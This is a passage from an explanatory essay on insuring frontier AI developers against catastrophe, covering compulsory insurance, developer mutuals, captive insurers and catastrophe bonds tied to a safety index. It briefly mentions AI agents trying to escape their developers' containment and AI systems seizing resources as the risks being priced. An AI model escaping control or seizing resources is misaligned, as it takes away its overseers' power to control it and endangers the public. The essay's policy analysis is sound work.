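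Companies often can't vouch for their own safeguards either. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 Accenture survey in which only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. In an IBM study from the same year, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. An insurer could spot a missing access control fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge whether a developer could contain an agent that was trying to escape.

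Even an insurer that estimates the danger accurately may not reward care. If a developer's agents aren't yet capable of escaping, the insurer could reasonably charge a low premium, but it would have to charge a careless developer with equally limited agents about the same. The premium would be accurate, but m would still be close to zero. The premium could also become outdated within the year if the developer trained a more capable model.

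### A mandate with high limits

Trout proposes compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier. It would cover only catastrophes, with limits high enough that one accident could cost insurers a lot. In the stake formula, a mandate moves part of the loss from E, which the developer pays, to L, which the insurer pays. For a solvent developer, each dollar moved reduces the stake by 1 − q, because the developer already expected the government to pay q of it. The premium then adds back m.

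If a solvent developer expects no government help, q is zero and the mandate can at best leave it as careful as before. If it expects the government to pay half, the mandate makes it more careful once m is above one half. A developer that couldn't have paid that part of the loss anyway had no stake in it, so any m above zero gives it more reason to take care.

The table shows how much care four developers take each year if they expect no government help. The insured ones have $2 billion of cover above a $100 million deductible. The last developer believes accidents are a tenth as likely as they are, but its insurer knows the true probability.

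| Developer | Uninsured | m = 0 | m = ½ | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent | $69 million | $58 million | $64 million | $69 million |
| $5 billion in assets | $35 million | $35 million | $44 million | $51 million |
| $1 billion in assets | zero | zero | zero | $9 million |
| Solvent but overconfident | zero | zero | zero | $6 million |

The mandate has the most effect on the mid-sized company, which has enough at stake to respond to a moderate discount. For the smallest company, $2 billion of cover is too little for the premium alone to have much effect, but the conditions of cover could still force it to take precautions.

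The last row matters because Trout's case for insuring rich developers rests largely on their mistakes about risk. He thinks founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that underestimates the danger most. A premium based on a better estimate would correct this, but only for the part of the loss that the insurer covers. The overconfident developer would spend $69 million if the insurer covered everything above the deductible and m were 1.

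A mandate doesn't change R, since customers who lose trust in a developer leave whether or not it is insured. It also doesn't make courts hold developers liable. Trout would therefore combine it with liability that doesn't depend on proving carelessness, so that insurers would gain less from fighting claims and more from preventing accidents. His precedent is workers' compensation. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Factories changed in many other ways over those years, so the whole decline can't be credited to insurers.

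### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, which would mainly affect m. If members are as good at spotting carelessness as he expects, the mutual could reward safeguards that an outside insurer wouldn't recognise. D and R would stay the same, and so would E if the limit didn't change.

A mutual with five members would struggle to raise enough money to pay a claim. If each member bought $2 billion of cover and had a 0.5% yearly chance of an accident, fair premiums would total $50 million a year, and the mutual would need 40 years of premiums to cover one full claim. Its members would have to put in capital at the start, buy reinsurance or agree to pay after an accident. If all five shared a $2 billion claim equally, the member at fault would pay $400 million. It would therefore bear a fifth of its own insured loss, even if its premium didn't depend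 on its risk.

A flaw in software that all five members used would be worse, because it could produce $10 billion in claims at once. Without reinsurance, the members would have to pay the whole sum themselves, and the mutual would have spread none of the risk. They would at least have had a reason to look for the flaw.

Antitrust law might also limit the mutual's power over its members. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but doesn't protect boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. If developers wouldn't form a mutual, he would have the government press insurers into forming a joint underwriting company, a pool for cover that no insurer sells alone. He expects this to bring higher premiums and more hostile relations with developers.

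### A ban on captives

A developer could meet an insurance mandate by buying a policy from a captive, an insurer that it owns. Trout would forbid this when the captive insures only its parent. He argues that such captives aren't independent enough to restrain a developer and can't solve problems that the whole industry shares.

When a solvent developer's captive pays a claim, the money comes from the developer's own group, so the loss counts fully toward the developer's stake, as if m were 1 in the formula. Making the developer switch to an outside insurer would lower that stake unless the insurer's premium perfectly reflected the developer's care. The ban therefore weakens the financial incentive somewhat but adds an independent inspector. That may be a good trade when the developer underestimates its own risks, but a poor one if the insurer only sends a questionnaire.

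For a developer with few assets, a captive (an insurer the developer owns) would add a reason to take care only if it held funds. A captive with $2 billion locked away for victims would put that sum at risk, much as collateral would, but one backed only by its parent's promise would add nothing to what the developer could lose.

### Bonds priced on a safety index

Catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers, would replace the insurer with investors. Each developer's payments to investors would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices similar to a credit rating. The index doesn't exist yet, but Reti and Weil suggest building it from the work of evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI safety institute.

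Investors in catastrophe bonds want to be paid much more than their expected losses. Reti and Weil assume that a bond would lose an average of 2% of its value a year and cost the developer 10% to 14% a year. If that whole cost moved in proportion to the developer's true risk, the developer would save five to seven dollars for each dollar of expected loss it prevented. In the formula, m would be between 5 and 7, which no ordinary insurer is likely to match.

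However, L would be small. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. With $500 million of bonds, each developer would have $100 million of cover with an m of 5, which would add $500 million to its stake and subtract $100 million. A solvent, uninsured developer would then raise its yearly spending on care from $69 million to about $71 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would have a much larger effect if the index were accurate.

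A high m also magnifies errors in the index. If the index rewarded published policies more than working barriers, a developer would have five to seven times the usual reason to publish policies. The first versions of the index could easily contain this kind of error, because an outsider can check a written policy more easily than a barrier.

The trigger for payment matters too. If investors paid only after a court found a developer liable, the bond would work like liability insurance, but victims might wait years. Investors could pay sooner if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, but that event might not match the harm. Investors could also pay once AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. Reti and Weil acknowledge that this could weaken each developer's incentive to take care, because the payout on its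 bond would no longer depend on its own accidents.

They suggest that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers had assumed. A simpler explanation would be that many investors already own plenty of technology shares, which an AI catastrophe would probably bring down at the same time.
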